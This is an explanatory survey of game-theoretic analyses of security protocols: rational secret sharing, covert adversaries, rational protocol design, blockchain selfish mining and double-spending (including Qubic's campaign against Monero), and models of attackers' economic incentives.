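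The secret-sharing scheme works if enough people reveal their shares. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, ask whether self-interested people would. They assume that each person most wants to learn the secret, and otherwise prefers that as few others as possible learn it. Everyone announces their share at the same time. The payoffs for A and B might then be as follows.

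| | B sends its share | B withholds its share |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends its share** | A 6, B 6 | A −2, B 10 |
| **A withholds its share** | A 10, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B sends its share, A gets 10 by withholding its own and 6 by sending it. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by sending. A therefore does better to withhold in either case, and so does B. So neither company reads the report, although both would have preferred to read it together.

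Larger groups have a similar problem. If three people hold shares and any two are enough, all three sending is an equilibrium, because one person who withholds changes nothing. But withholding never makes a person worse off, and it makes them better off if exactly one of the others sends. Halpern and Teague therefore expect rational people to withhold.

Spreading the exchange over ten rounds doesn't help either. Nobody sends a share in round ten, because there is no later round in which the other company could retaliate by withholding its own. Nobody then has a reason to send one in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Halpern and Teague proved that this happens in every protocol whose maximum length the participants know, including protocols for exchanging secrets fairly. All the standard protocols they found for such exchanges had a known maximum length.

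### Ending at a random time

The unravelling needs a known last round, so making the end unpredictable prevents it. In the protocol from *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006), the dealer hands out new shares in every round. With probability β they are shares of the real key, and otherwise they are shares of a fake. A company can't tell which from its own share, but once the companies combine their shares they can recognise a fake, for example because it lies outside the range of valid keys. If they find a fake, they go on to the next round. If either company withholds its share, the other never sends one again.

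A company that withholds learns the key alone if the round is real and never learns it if the round is fake. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

β × (value of learning alone) + (1 − β) × (value of not learning) ≤ value of everyone learning.

With the payoffs in the table, this condition becomes 10β ≤ 6, so β can be up to 0.6. At exactly 0.6 the companies are indifferent, and Gordon and Katz require β to be strictly lower. If β is 0.5, cheating is worth 5 and honesty 6, and the companies finish after two rounds on average.

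The dealer has to know roughly how much each company values being the only one to learn the key. If that value is really 20, cheating at β = 0.5 is worth 10 and both companies will cheat. A dealer who knows only that the value is at most 100 has to keep β below 0.06, and the exchange then takes about 17 rounds on average.

Halpern and Teague had already found a randomised protocol for three people. In its basic form, each person tosses a coin and sends a share only after heads. Someone who gets heads and withholds their share learns the secret alone only if the other two also get heads, which happens a quarter of the time. But if exactly two people get heads, the third learns the secret without sending anything. Halpern and Teague prevented this with a joint calculation that reveals only whether the number of heads is odd. People with heads send their shares only if it is. With the payoffs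 of 10, 6 and 0, the chance of heads can be at most about 55%. At that chance, all three get heads about once in six rounds, and each round has five steps, so the exchange takes about 30 steps on average.

Halpern and Teague also claimed that no secret-sharing protocol could work for two self-interested people. Gordon and Katz showed that one could, by dropping the proof's assumption that the dealer always hands out valid shares. They also showed that the dealer doesn't have to take part in every round. The dealer distributes signed shares once, and the participants then use a joint calculation to produce the real and fake shares for each round.

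Both protocols require everyone to send at the same moment, which is hard to guarantee over the internet. If A can wait for B's share, it can open the report and send nothing. B expects this and waits too. According to *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (Dani, Movahedi and Saia, 2012), Kol and Naor showed that when messages are not simultaneous, no exact equilibrium lets both parties learn the secret, but they found a protocol in which a party gains very little by cheating. Dani and colleagues reduced the number of messages for large groups. In their protocol, doubling the group adds a roughly fixed amount to what each person sends, instead of doubling it. The protocols in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, by Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, work without simultaneous messages, even on networks with unpredictable delays.

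### Empty threats

Gordon and Katz's protocol depends on each company's threat to stop for good if the other withholds a share. Carrying out this threat hurts both companies. If A withholds in a fake round and B stops, both get 0, when they could still get 6 by continuing. But if A expects B to forgive it, A can withhold in every round until a real one comes up and then read the report alone. B's threat can still work if both companies believe it, since neither gains by sending shares to a company that will never send any back.

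An empty threat is a punishment that the punisher would not want to carry out when the time came. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) describes a two-player example. Player 1 picks a number, applies a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and sends the result. Player 2 then tries to name the original number. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. But if both players send 0, each gets 2, and if only one does, each gets −2.

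The game has an equilibrium in which both players avoid 0 and choose at random. Player 1 then almost always wins 1, and would expect −2 from sending 0, because player 2's strategy never answers with 0. But if player 2 received 0, it would get 2 by answering with 0 and −2 by doing anything else. Player 2's threat not to answer with 0 is therefore not credible, so player 1 should send 0.

Game theorists usually exclude empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. This requirement is too strict for cryptography because, for any scrambled message, some program has the right answer built in, so no practical program is the best response to every message.

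Gradwohl and colleagues therefore exclude an equilibrium only if a player could gain by departing from it, assuming the other player then responds sensibly. They call the remaining equilibria *threat-free* Nash equilibria. Their definition covers two players who take turns, so it does not apply to Gordon and Katz's simultaneous exchange. They leave the design of a threat-free protocol for secret sharing to later work.

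### Coalitions and unpredictable members

A Nash equilibrium rules out gains by one player acting alone, but several players may cheat together. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call a protocol *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* members can make even one of its members better off by cheating. They count a gain by just one member because that member may have taken over the others' computers or may be paying them.

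Some participants may also want things that the designer did not expect. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, people who shared files got nothing in return and risked a lawsuit. Almost 70% of users shared no files, as the theory predicts, but the top 1% of computers supplied nearly half of all responses. A protocol is *t*-immune if up to *t* members can do anything without making the others worse off. A (*k*,*t*)-robust protocol is *t*-immune and also prevents a coalition of *k* from gaining by deviating, even if *t* other members behave unpredictably.

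The protocol for A and B is not even 1-immune, because if B's computer breaks down and never sends a share, A can't read the report. Immunity requires spare shares. Suppose seven people hold shares and any three can recover the secret. Two cheats can't recover it by themselves. If both send false shares, the five true ones still lie on the same parabola, and a standard error-correcting method finds it. The cheats can't stop the others from learning the secret, so they gain nothing, however much they value being the only ones to know it. The designer only needs to know that nobody would prefer not to learn the secret. The same arrangement also works with one self-interested cheat and one member who behaves unpredictably.

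In this larger group, sending the real shares immediately is an equilibrium. Halpern and Teague's objection still applies, though, because withholding a share never makes anyone worse off and could make them better off. Abraham and colleagues therefore keep the fake rounds, and the exchange takes two rounds on average.

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, asked when a group can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages. This depends on the group's size and which tools it has. The table shows the smallest group that can always replace the mediator when two members may collude and one may behave unpredictably.

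| Smallest group | What the group needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Private messages only | Exact, with a fixed maximum length |
| 8 | Known payoffs and a way to punish cheats | Exact, with no fixed maximum length |
| 7 | A way to broadcast to everyone | Cheats can gain a tiny amount |
| 6 | Cryptography | Cheats can gain a tiny amount |
| 4 | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Cheats can gain a tiny amount |

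Smaller groups can still do some tasks without a mediator, but not others. The fixed length in the top row doesn't contradict Halpern and Teague, because the results in the table require only a robust equilibrium and allow strategies that are never better than another and sometimes worse.

Members who do not act out of self-interest can also help. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, by Ong, Parkes and colleagues, gives a simple protocol in which a few honest members are enough for a large group of rational ones to recover the secret with high probability.

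### Cheats who fear detection

Secret sharing is also a building block of multiparty computation, in which several people calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. For example, A and B could find out which of them lost more money to break-ins last year without revealing either figure.

No protocol can force participants to enter true data. Suppose A and B want to know whether exactly one of them has had a break-in. If A lies about its own record, the result will be wrong. A can reverse it to get the right answer, but B is misled. A trusted mediator would not prevent this, so the methods above work only for calculations in which no participant gains by lying.

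Cryptographers usually assume either that participants follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages, or that they may do anything at all. Protocols that protect against the first kind of participant are efficient but offer weak security, while those that protect against the second are less efficient. Aumann and Lindell (2010) propose an intermediate model in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but not if it is likely to be caught, perhaps because it is a business that would lose its reputation. The *deterrence factor* is the minimum probability of detecting an attempt to cheat.

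Their protocol for two parties builds on one by Andrew Yao, in which one company scrambles the calculation and the other runs it without seeing the first company's data. The first company could cheat by scrambling a different calculation that leaks the other's data. In the new protocol, the first company prepares several scrambled copies. The other picks all but one at random, unscrambles and checks them, and runs the last one. If one of ten copies is false, it escapes the check one time in ten.

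A dishonest company could also tamper with how the other enters its data, so the protocol splits each bit of that data into several random pieces. With *c* copies and *p* pieces, the deterrence factor is

(1 − 1/*c*) × (1 − 1/2ᵖ⁻¹).

Aumann and Lindell's protocol, using three copies of the garbled circuit and splitting each input into three pieces, catches a cheater with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Ten of each raise the probability to about 90%. The amount of data sent grows in proportion to the number of copies, here three or ten. In one of the best protocols of the time against participants who may do anything, it grew in proportion to a security setting of at least 680.

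A company's payoffs determine whether the risk deters it. Suppose the other company's data are worth 10. If a company that is caught learns nothing, a deterrence factor of 50% makes cheating unprofitable if the penalty for being caught is more than 10. At 90%, a penalty of just over 1.1 is enough. If the cheat keeps the data even when caught, the penalty must be more than 20 at 50%, or just over 11 at 90%. Aumann and Lindell define security for both cases. The chance of detection is the same whatever the cheat's motives, but an attacker who doesn't mind being caught can still take the data.

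In the original version, the victim knows about the cheating but can't prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) builds on an improvement by Asharov and Orlandi that gives the victim a proof anyone can check, so a third party can punish the cheat. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) proposes that each participant pay a deposit and lose it if such a proof appears. In the example with a deterrence factor of 50%, a deposit of more than 10 would be enough if a company that is caught learns nothing. A program on a blockchain could hold the deposits.

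Deposits also avoid Halpern and Teague's impossibility result, which assumes that each participant's ranking of the outcomes is fixed. Losing a large enough deposit can make learning the secret alone worse than sharing it. This requires putting a monetary value on every outcome, and fines don't always work as planned. *SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019) describes a study of a nursery that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Parents treated the fine as a fee for extra childcare and came even later, and kept doing so after the nursery dropped the fine.

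### A game between designer and attacker

Rational protocol design, the framework of Garay and colleagues, replaces the game among the participants with a game between the protocol's designer and an outside attacker. The designer publishes a protocol, and the attacker studies it before choosing an attack, which may include corrupting some participants, such as by breaking into their computers. This makes it a Stackelberg game with the designer as leader. It is also zero-sum, so the designer wants to make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible.

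That payoff is the value of the breaches the attacker achieves minus the cost of corrupting participants. In the main example, the attacker wants to learn private data or to change the result of a joint calculation. Its expected payoff is

An attacker's expected payoff can be modelled as the value of breaking privacy times the chance of doing so, plus the value of a false result times the chance of causing one, minus the cost of corrupting each participant times the number corrupted.

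Garay and colleagues decide what counts as a breach by comparing the protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted mediator collects everyone's data and returns the result. The attacker earns nothing for what it could also have done in the ideal version, such as learning the data of participants it has corrupted. If more than one set of breaches could explain what the attacker achieved, only the least valuable set counts.

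A protocol is *attack-payoff secure* if the attacker's best payoff against it does not exceed their best payoff against the ideal version by more than a negligible amount. It is *attack-payoff optimal* if no other protocol gives the attacker a lower best payoff. The second definition lets a designer compare protocols when none is attack-payoff secure.

Suppose five people run a joint calculation and corrupting each of them costs the attacker 2. Garay and colleagues describe a protocol that keeps data private as long as most participants are honest and gives the right result however many are corrupt. To break privacy, the attacker has to corrupt three people, which costs 6. If the private data are worth 5 to the attacker, it does best by doing nothing. This result assumes that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts.

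They also give a protocol against attackers who choose their victims while the protocol runs. In the example, it is secure if breaking privacy is worth 6.5 and a false result is worth 1. But if each kind of breach is worth 20, no protocol is secure for every calculation.

With only two participants, the designer can still limit the damage. Garay and colleagues' protocol randomly chooses which participant gets the result first. An attacker who has corrupted one participant can stop the protocol as soon as that participant has the result, but half the time the honest one already has it. If the attacker's payoff is 10 for breaking privacy and 8 for a false result, minus 1 for corrupting a participant, the best the attacker can get is 8/2 − 1 = 3. For some calculations, no protocol can reduce this further.

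For other calculations, cryptographers have protocols with a small failure probability that the designer can choose. If the breaches are worth 18 in total and corrupting a participant costs 1, a failure rate below 1 in 18 makes every attack unprofitable. Such a protocol is attack-payoff secure, although it still fails sometimes. The designer must know the payoffs to choose this rate.

Garay and colleagues also prove that designers can build protocols in parts. A designer can analyse a protocol as if the participants had a perfect broadcast channel, then replace the channel with a protocol that is secure against a worst-case attacker, without noticeably helping the attacker. They argue that earlier protocols for rational participants would fail after such a replacement. The guarantee is weaker if the replacement is secure only against rational attackers. Badertscher, Garay and colleagues later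 applied the framework to Bitcoin in *But Why Does It Work?*.

All these guarantees depend on the payoffs. If the private data in the example with five people are worth 9 instead of 5, corrupting three people for 6 becomes profitable. The estimated cost of corruption can also be wrong. Garay and colleagues assume in their results that each additional participant costs the same to corrupt. If all five run the same software, an attacker could use one exploit to take over the whole group for little more than 2. The general framework allows a different cost for each set of participants, so a designer who knows about the shared flaw could account for it.

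### Security for all preferences

A designer who doesn't know the participants' preferences could require a protocol to be secure whatever those preferences are. Under the definition in *On Defendability of Security Properties* (Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor, 2014), a protocol meets this requirement if, for all possible preferences, every rational way of playing the protocol achieves its goal. In contract signing, for example, the goal could be that either both sides receive a signed copy or neither does.

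Requiring a protocol to meet its goal in every rational run, whatever the participants' preferences, is provably the same as requiring it to meet the goal in every possible run. This holds for any definition of rational play that doesn't depend on the names of the strategies, including Nash equilibrium, because any behaviour is rational under some set of preferences. For instance, if everyone is indifferent between all outcomes, nobody can gain by changing strategy, so every run is an equilibrium. Considering all preferences therefore removes the advantage of assuming that participants are rational.

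Jamroga and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. They specify a group of *defenders*, who prefer every outcome that achieves the goal to every outcome that doesn't, and allow everyone else to have any preferences. For example, a bank and its customers all want to prevent fraud on their accounts, while a thief's preferences may be unknown. They measure a protocol's security by the smallest groups of defenders that make it work.

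A protocol can fail in a Nash equilibrium even if every participant is a defender. Suppose a connection between A and B is secure only if both install an update. If neither has installed it, neither gains by doing so alone, so staying insecure is an equilibrium although both want security. Jamroga and colleagues show that this kind of failure disappears if participants never settle on an equilibrium when another is better for all of them. A and B would then both install the update.

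## Incentives in blockchain protocols

Secret-sharing protocols mostly serve a known group of people. Bitcoin's protocol is open to anyone, and participants can use as many false identities as they like. It relies on payments to make following the rules worthwhile.

### How Bitcoin pays for its record

Bitcoin is a currency without a bank. Computers around the world keep copies of a single record of payments, the blockchain, and have to agree on its contents. The record grows in blocks, each containing a batch of payments and a reference to the previous block. To add a block, a computer has to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of random guesses, but other computers can check the answer instantly. False identities don't help miners, the people who run the computers that solve these puzzles, because only computing power improves their chance of finding a solution.

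A miner whose block joins the record receives new bitcoins and the fees that users attach to their payments. In *Majority is Not Required*, Georghiades, Mishra and colleagues (2023) report that in one week of April 2023 a block earned 6.25 new bitcoins and an average of 0.16 in fees. If two miners solve the puzzle at about the same time, the record splits into two branches. Under the protocol, miners should build on the longest branch, and blocks on the abandoned branch earn nothing, so each miner has a reason to publish a block immediately and to build where others are building. In *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013) showed that mining has a Nash equilibrium in which everyone follows the standard rules.

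Bitcoin's payment record is safe only while miners who follow the rules hold most of the computing power, because anyone with more than half of it can outpace the others and rewrite recent payments. Azouvi and Hicks estimate that controlling half of the computing power for an hour would have cost about $670,000 in May 2019. If the price of bitcoin falls, some miners lose money and leave, which makes an attack cheaper.

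### Withholding blocks

Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that a miner without a majority of the mining power can earn more than its fair share by breaking the rules. In their strategy, selfish mining, a miner who finds a block keeps it secret and starts work on the next one, while everyone else keeps working on a puzzle that the selfish miner has already solved.

If the selfish miner also finds the next block, it is two blocks ahead. It keeps mining in secret until the others are only one block behind, then publishes its whole branch. That branch is the longest, so the others lose their blocks. If somebody else finds the next block, the selfish miner immediately publishes its hidden block, which creates a tie. The selfish miner and a fraction γ of the other miners (measured by computing power) then build on the selfish miner's block. The tie ends when the next block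 makes one branch longer.

Write α for the selfish miner's share of all computing power. Its long-run share of accepted blocks is

[α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] ÷ [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

This is more than α when α exceeds (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). The threshold is one third if γ is 0, one quarter if γ is 1/2, and zero if γ is 1. The table shows the selfish miner's share of accepted blocks.

| Share of computing power | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
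|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Selfish mining loses money at first. Suppose the selfish miner has 40% of the mining power and γ is 0. Of every 100 blocks found, about 30 end up on abandoned branches, 6 from the selfish miner and 24 from everyone else. The selfish miner is left with 34 blocks instead of the 40 it would get by mining honestly, but those 34 are about 48% of the 70 blocks that count.

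The selfish miner gains when Bitcoin makes the puzzle easier. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks, to keep blocks arriving about every ten minutes. With 30% fewer accepted blocks, 2,016 blocks take about 20 days, and the selfish miner's income during that time is 15% below normal. Its income then rises to 21% above normal, and it recovers its losses in another two weeks.

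Eyal and Sirer argue that other miners would then want to join the selfish group until it had a majority. They propose a rule change under which miners who see a tie would choose a branch at random. This sets γ to 1/2 and protects Bitcoin against groups with less than a quarter of the mining power.

The real value of γ was unknown. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) points out that most miners use private software, so there was no evidence that they build on the first block they receive, as Eyal and Sirer had assumed. The thresholds may also be too high. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (2015), Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar found that once a model includes the time blocks take to travel across the network, a miner of any size has some selfish strategy that earns more than honest mining.

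### Why Bitcoin keeps working

Badertscher and colleagues started from the opposite puzzle. Large groups of miners could combine to attack Bitcoin, yet nobody had seen a split or serious slowdown caused by such an attack. They treated Bitcoin as a game between designer and attacker, using rational protocol design. The attacker may control any number of miners, and its payoff is

(value of a block × blocks added to the record) − (cost of a guess × guesses made).

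The designer has the same payoff for the honest miners' blocks, minus a huge penalty if the record splits. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker can slow the honest miners down without gaining anything.

Badertscher and colleagues find that if every block earns the same reward, an attacker of any size does best by mining as the protocol prescribes. This seems to contradict Eyal and Sirer's result because Badertscher and colleagues assume that the puzzle's difficulty never changes. Under that assumption, the selfish miner in the example would keep earning 34 blocks instead of 40.

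Honest miners also have to be paid enough to continue. If a guess costs $1 and succeeds one time in 1,000, a block costs $1,000 to find on average. If the reward is worth less than that, honest miners do best to stop.

Fees complicate the result because they make some blocks worth more than others. Suppose one payment carries a very large fee and the rest carry almost none. If only one miner knows about that payment, the miner will keep it private, although the protocol requires sharing it. If an honest miner has already collected the fee, an attacker with a majority of the mining power can replace that block with its own.

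Badertscher and colleagues prove that the attacker has no reason to steal blocks if users always supply enough payments with the highest allowed fee, because every miner can then fill every block to the maximum reward. If this condition fails, Bitcoin is still secure as long as honest miners control most of the computing power. The condition will matter more in future, because Bitcoin's design gradually reduces the number of new coins per block to zero, leaving miners with only the fees. Badertscher and colleagues suggest setting a fixed total for the fees each block may collect.

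The model leaves out bribery. It also assumes that miners care only about a payment's fee, so it doesn't cover a miner who wants to cancel their own payment.

### Spending the same coins twice

In a double-spending attack, the attacker pays a seller and secretly builds a branch in which the same coins go back to the attacker. The seller waits until several more blocks, known as confirmations, have followed the payment, then hands over the goods. If the secret branch is longer, the attacker publishes it and keeps both the goods and the coins.

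An attacker who controls a majority of a blockchain's computing power will eventually succeed. *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* (Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, 2021) lists several such attacks. Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency, suffered three in August 2020, and an attack on Verge in February 2021 erased 200 days of payments. Attackers can rent the computing power, and by one estimate an hour's majority on Bitcoin Gold cost only a few hundred dollars.

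The 2018 payoffs can't explain these attacks, even with an added prize for splitting the record, because an attacker can always earn more than the prize by mining honestly for longer. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas therefore let the value of block rewards fall over time, so that honest mining eventually stops being profitable. With figures based on Ethereum Classic, an attack then becomes the best choice if the prize is large enough. The attacker does better to rent computing power for a planned stay of one week and to buy machines for a planned stay of 40 weeks.

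Badertscher, Lu and Zikas show how to deter a rational attacker by requiring enough confirmations. Suppose renting a majority of the mining power costs $10,000 an hour more than the rented machines earn, and honest miners find a block every ten minutes. If sellers wait for six confirmations, an attack takes about an hour and is worthwhile for any theft of more than $10,000. If they wait for 600, it takes about 100 hours and the theft has to exceed $1 million. But choosing a long enough wait requires knowing how much the attacker stands to gain.

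Georghiades and colleagues study when double-spending is profitable for an attacker without a majority of the mining power. In their model, sellers wait for six confirmations, so the attacker has to find seven blocks before the other miners do. If it succeeds, it can reverse every payment in one block, which totalled 775 bitcoins on average in April 2023, and it also collects seven block rewards. They assume the whole network spends 6.41 bitcoins on each block, the most it could spend without losing money. The table applies their formulas to three cases.

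| Attacker's share of power | Confirmations | Chance of success | Expected gain (bitcoins) | Cost (bitcoins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 2.4% | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| 26% | 6 | 3.0% | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| 26% | 20 | 0.05% | 0.4 | 68.3 |

The attack therefore becomes profitable when the attacker has just over a quarter of the power, but only if sellers accept six confirmations for very large payments. Georghiades and colleagues acknowledge that careful sellers wait longer. Their model also gives the attacker an unusual advantage by letting it reverse a whole block, but the modelled attacker, unlike a real one, can't give up when it falls behind.

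They argue that security shouldn't depend on sellers' caution, and that miners should keep the value of the payments in each block low enough that an attack is unprofitable. Alternatively, a fee of 1.25–1.5% of each payment would attract enough computing power to protect the existing traffic. At 1.25%, the fees on an average block would be 9.7 bitcoins, about 60 times what miners were collecting.

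### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In 2025, researchers had a rare chance to watch selfish mining on a live network when Qubic, a blockchain project with its own token, attacked Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. According to Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?*, Qubic offered Monero miners three times their usual earnings to join its pool, a group that mines together and shares the income. Qubic sold the Monero they mined, used half of the proceeds to buy and destroy its own tokens, and paid the miners the other half as bonuses.

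The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* reported that Qubic's share of Monero's computing power had risen from under 2% in May to over 27%. Qubic's founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, announced a plan to take a majority in August and called it an "economic demo". Qubic's network operators voted to reject other miners' blocks once Qubic had a majority. In August Qubic declared success, and The Defiant's *Qubic Overtakes Monero's Hash Rate in Live "51% Takeover Demo"* repeated the claim and described how the pool had withheld blocks.

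In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested these claims. Monero's blocks don't show who mined them, so they combined records from Monero nodes, Qubic traffic that Monero users had collected, and keys that Qubic later released to identify its rewards. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.4%) to Qubic. Its share approached or briefly passed 50% in a few hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

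The Qubic pool withheld blocks. In ten periods, Lee and Kim found many more abandoned blocks than usual, often several in a row. Qubic's blocks usually had timestamps earlier than or close to those of competing blocks, even though they reached other computers later. Because they arrived late, almost no other miners built on them in a tie, so γ was close to 0 and the threshold for profit was one third. The next table compares Qubic's share of accepted blocks in each period with the share that Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts when γ is 0.

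| Period | Share of blocks found | Predicted share of accepted blocks | Actual share of accepted blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| 1 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| 9 | 34.4% | 35.3% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 33.7% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 32.6% | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| 6 | 32.2% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 30.5% | 28.9% |
| 8 | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 23.8% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

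Qubic got less than its fair share in all five periods when it found less than a third of the blocks, as the theory predicts. When it found more than a third, it gained in two periods, roughly broke even in two and lost badly in one. In period 2, the one with the bad loss, it lost all 14 ties and repeatedly mined two rival blocks of its own, probably because its computers were poorly coordinated. The period was short, with only 132 accepted blocks.

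Qubic didn't follow the textbook strategy exactly. In period 8, it often published while still two blocks ahead, which avoided ties but gave up some of the possible gain.

Qubic's campaign earned it 11,045 Monero blocks over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 that Lee and Kim estimate it would have earned by mining honestly. It fell short despite gaining about 462 extra blocks because Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, which made the puzzles easier soon after each period.

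Monero's users also took a countermeasure that the model doesn't include. They connected to Qubic's network, reconstructed some of the hidden blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic encrypted its messages, and when users recovered the first key, it changed the encryption several times. It then left the payments out of the drafts it sent to its miners, so outsiders couldn't rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim couldn't tell how much the early publication had affected Qubic's income.

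A pool that cared only about block rewards would have stopped withholding. Qubic's promotion of the campaign and the way it used the proceeds suggest that it wanted publicity and a higher price for its token. But between 1 August and 17 October, the token lost 43% of its value, while Monero lost 1%. Lee and Kim note that the attention may still have been worth something to Qubic.

### Profit from outside the system

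Qubic paid its miners partly with money from outside Monero. An attacker can also pay miners who haven't joined it. When two branches tie, most miners earn the same reward on either one, so a small bribe could persuade them to choose the selfish miner's. If bribes raised the share of other miners' power that does so (γ) from 0 to nearly 1, a selfish miner with 30% of the total power would see its share of accepted blocks rise from 27% to almost 38%, minus the cost of the bribes.

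Other attackers may want the currency to fail. Kroll and colleagues named an attack with this aim a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to ruin America's gold reserve to make his own gold more valuable.

In *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, Ford and Böhme (2019) argue that an attack that looks irrational inside a system can be profitable overall. Their argument applies to systems that are open to anonymous participants and safe only because an attack would lose money inside them. It also assumes that someone outside can raise as much money as the system is worth. That person can borrow the system's coins, sell them, carry out the attack and buy the coins back after the price falls.

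For example, an attacker borrows and sells coins worth $100 million and spends $10 million on an attack. If the price falls by 30%, the attacker buys the coins back for $70 million and profits by $20 million. Even if the attack works only half the time and the price otherwise stays the same, the average profit is $5 million.

Ford and Böhme conclude that assuming rational participants adds nothing to the security of an open system. Either the system stays secure when participants violate the assumption, in which case it was already secure against a worst-case attacker, or it doesn't, and someone can profit from breaking the system. Jamroga and colleagues' result about protocols that must work for all preferences supports much the same conclusion, since outside bets can give a participant almost any preference.

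Ford and Böhme describe their argument as an informal sketch and set out some of its limits. It may not apply to closed groups whose members have signed contracts, where victims can sue, or to a national currency whose users have to prove their identity. Guarantees such as (*k*,*t*)-robustness are easier to achieve in such closed systems. An open system might also use payments only to attract participants and assume that most will then behave honestly. That avoids the argument, but only by assuming honesty instead of rationality.

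Another reply is to include the outside profit in the model. The prize in Badertscher, Lu and Zikas's model can represent any gain from splitting the record, including a bet against the currency, and sellers can then wait long enough before accepting a payment to make the attack unprofitable. But sellers can't see how much an attacker has bet. Longer waits also only prevent attackers from reversing payments, so an attacker with a majority could still frighten investors by refusing to include anyone's payments.

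An attacker who bets on a coin's price falling needs people willing to take the other side, has to build its position without alarming them, and makes money only if the price does fall. Monero's price was 1% lower at the end of Qubic's campaign than at the start, despite weeks of publicity about a takeover. At its lowest it was down about 20%, so a well-timed bet could have made money, but the price data can't show whether Qubic caused the fall.

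Ford and Böhme think obstacles such as risk and cost explain why attacks on large currencies are rare. They expect this protection to weaken as a currency grows, because larger markets for betting on it develop.

One recommendation is to either close the system to anonymous participants or design it for a worst-case attacker. No design can withstand misbehaviour by everyone, so an open system must still assume that enough of its participants are honest. Bitcoin assumes that honest participants control a majority of the computing power, and mining rewards were supposed to justify that assumption.

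## Predicting which attacks will come

A company that can patch only some of its flaws each month has to guess which ones attackers will use. It can infer this from attackers' incentives, as in most of the games described so far, or from records of past attacks.

### Attackers who avoid work

Mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, ignore most of the flaws they could use. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute this to the work of building an exploit. In their model, an attacker keeps using an old exploit until the gain from a new one justifies that work.

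Suppose an exploit works on 100,000 machines, each worth $1 a month to the attacker, and users patch 10% of the remaining machines each month. The attacker could spend $500,000 to build a second exploit that works on all 100,000, using a flaw that nobody is patching yet. If that money could earn 5% a month elsewhere, each month of delay saves $25,000. At first the second exploit would add nothing, because the first already works on every machine. After three months it would add 27,100 machines, worth $27,100 a month, so waiting any longer would cost more than it saves. If users patched half as fast, the attacker would wait six months.

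If the second exploit also worked on 30,000 machines running a different version of the software, the attacker would build it immediately. If exploits cost nothing to build, the attacker would have no reason to hold back. Allodi and colleagues treat this all-powerful attacker as a special case of their model.

They tested the model on records that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers by 2013. Each of the 2.3 million rows describes a pair of successive attacks on similar machines. The attacks involved 1,573 distinct signatures, the patterns that identify an attack.

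| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The second attack usually uses the same flaw as the first | True for all four types of software |
| Attackers rarely use two flaws in the same version | True for plug-ins and office software, unclear for servers, with one exception in Internet Explorer |
| Attackers wait at least 100 to 400 days before changing exploits | A second attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days |

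About 20% of the pairs used the same exploit even 1,000 days apart. The exception in Internet Explorer fits the model, because the second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first and took almost no effort to build. The number of machines attacked also varied with the ease and impact of exploits as predicted, but the full regression explained only 13% of the variation.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern. They suggest that a defender who can't update a system, such as a factory's control system, could block the one exploit in common use. This wouldn't stop a specialised group targeting that factory.

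### Fraudsters who filter their victims

Attackers also choose which people to target. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley asks why fraudsters use a story that most people recognise as a scam. Sending e-mails takes little effort, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes a lot. An implausible story reduces that work by putting off people who would become suspicious before paying.

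Suppose each reply takes $20 of a fraudster's time and each victim pays $2,000. A plausible story that draws 10,000 replies and 50 victims earns $100,000 but costs $200,000. An implausible one that draws 500 replies and 30 victims earns $60,000 and costs $10,000. The fraudster does better with the implausible story, even though it draws 20 fewer victims.

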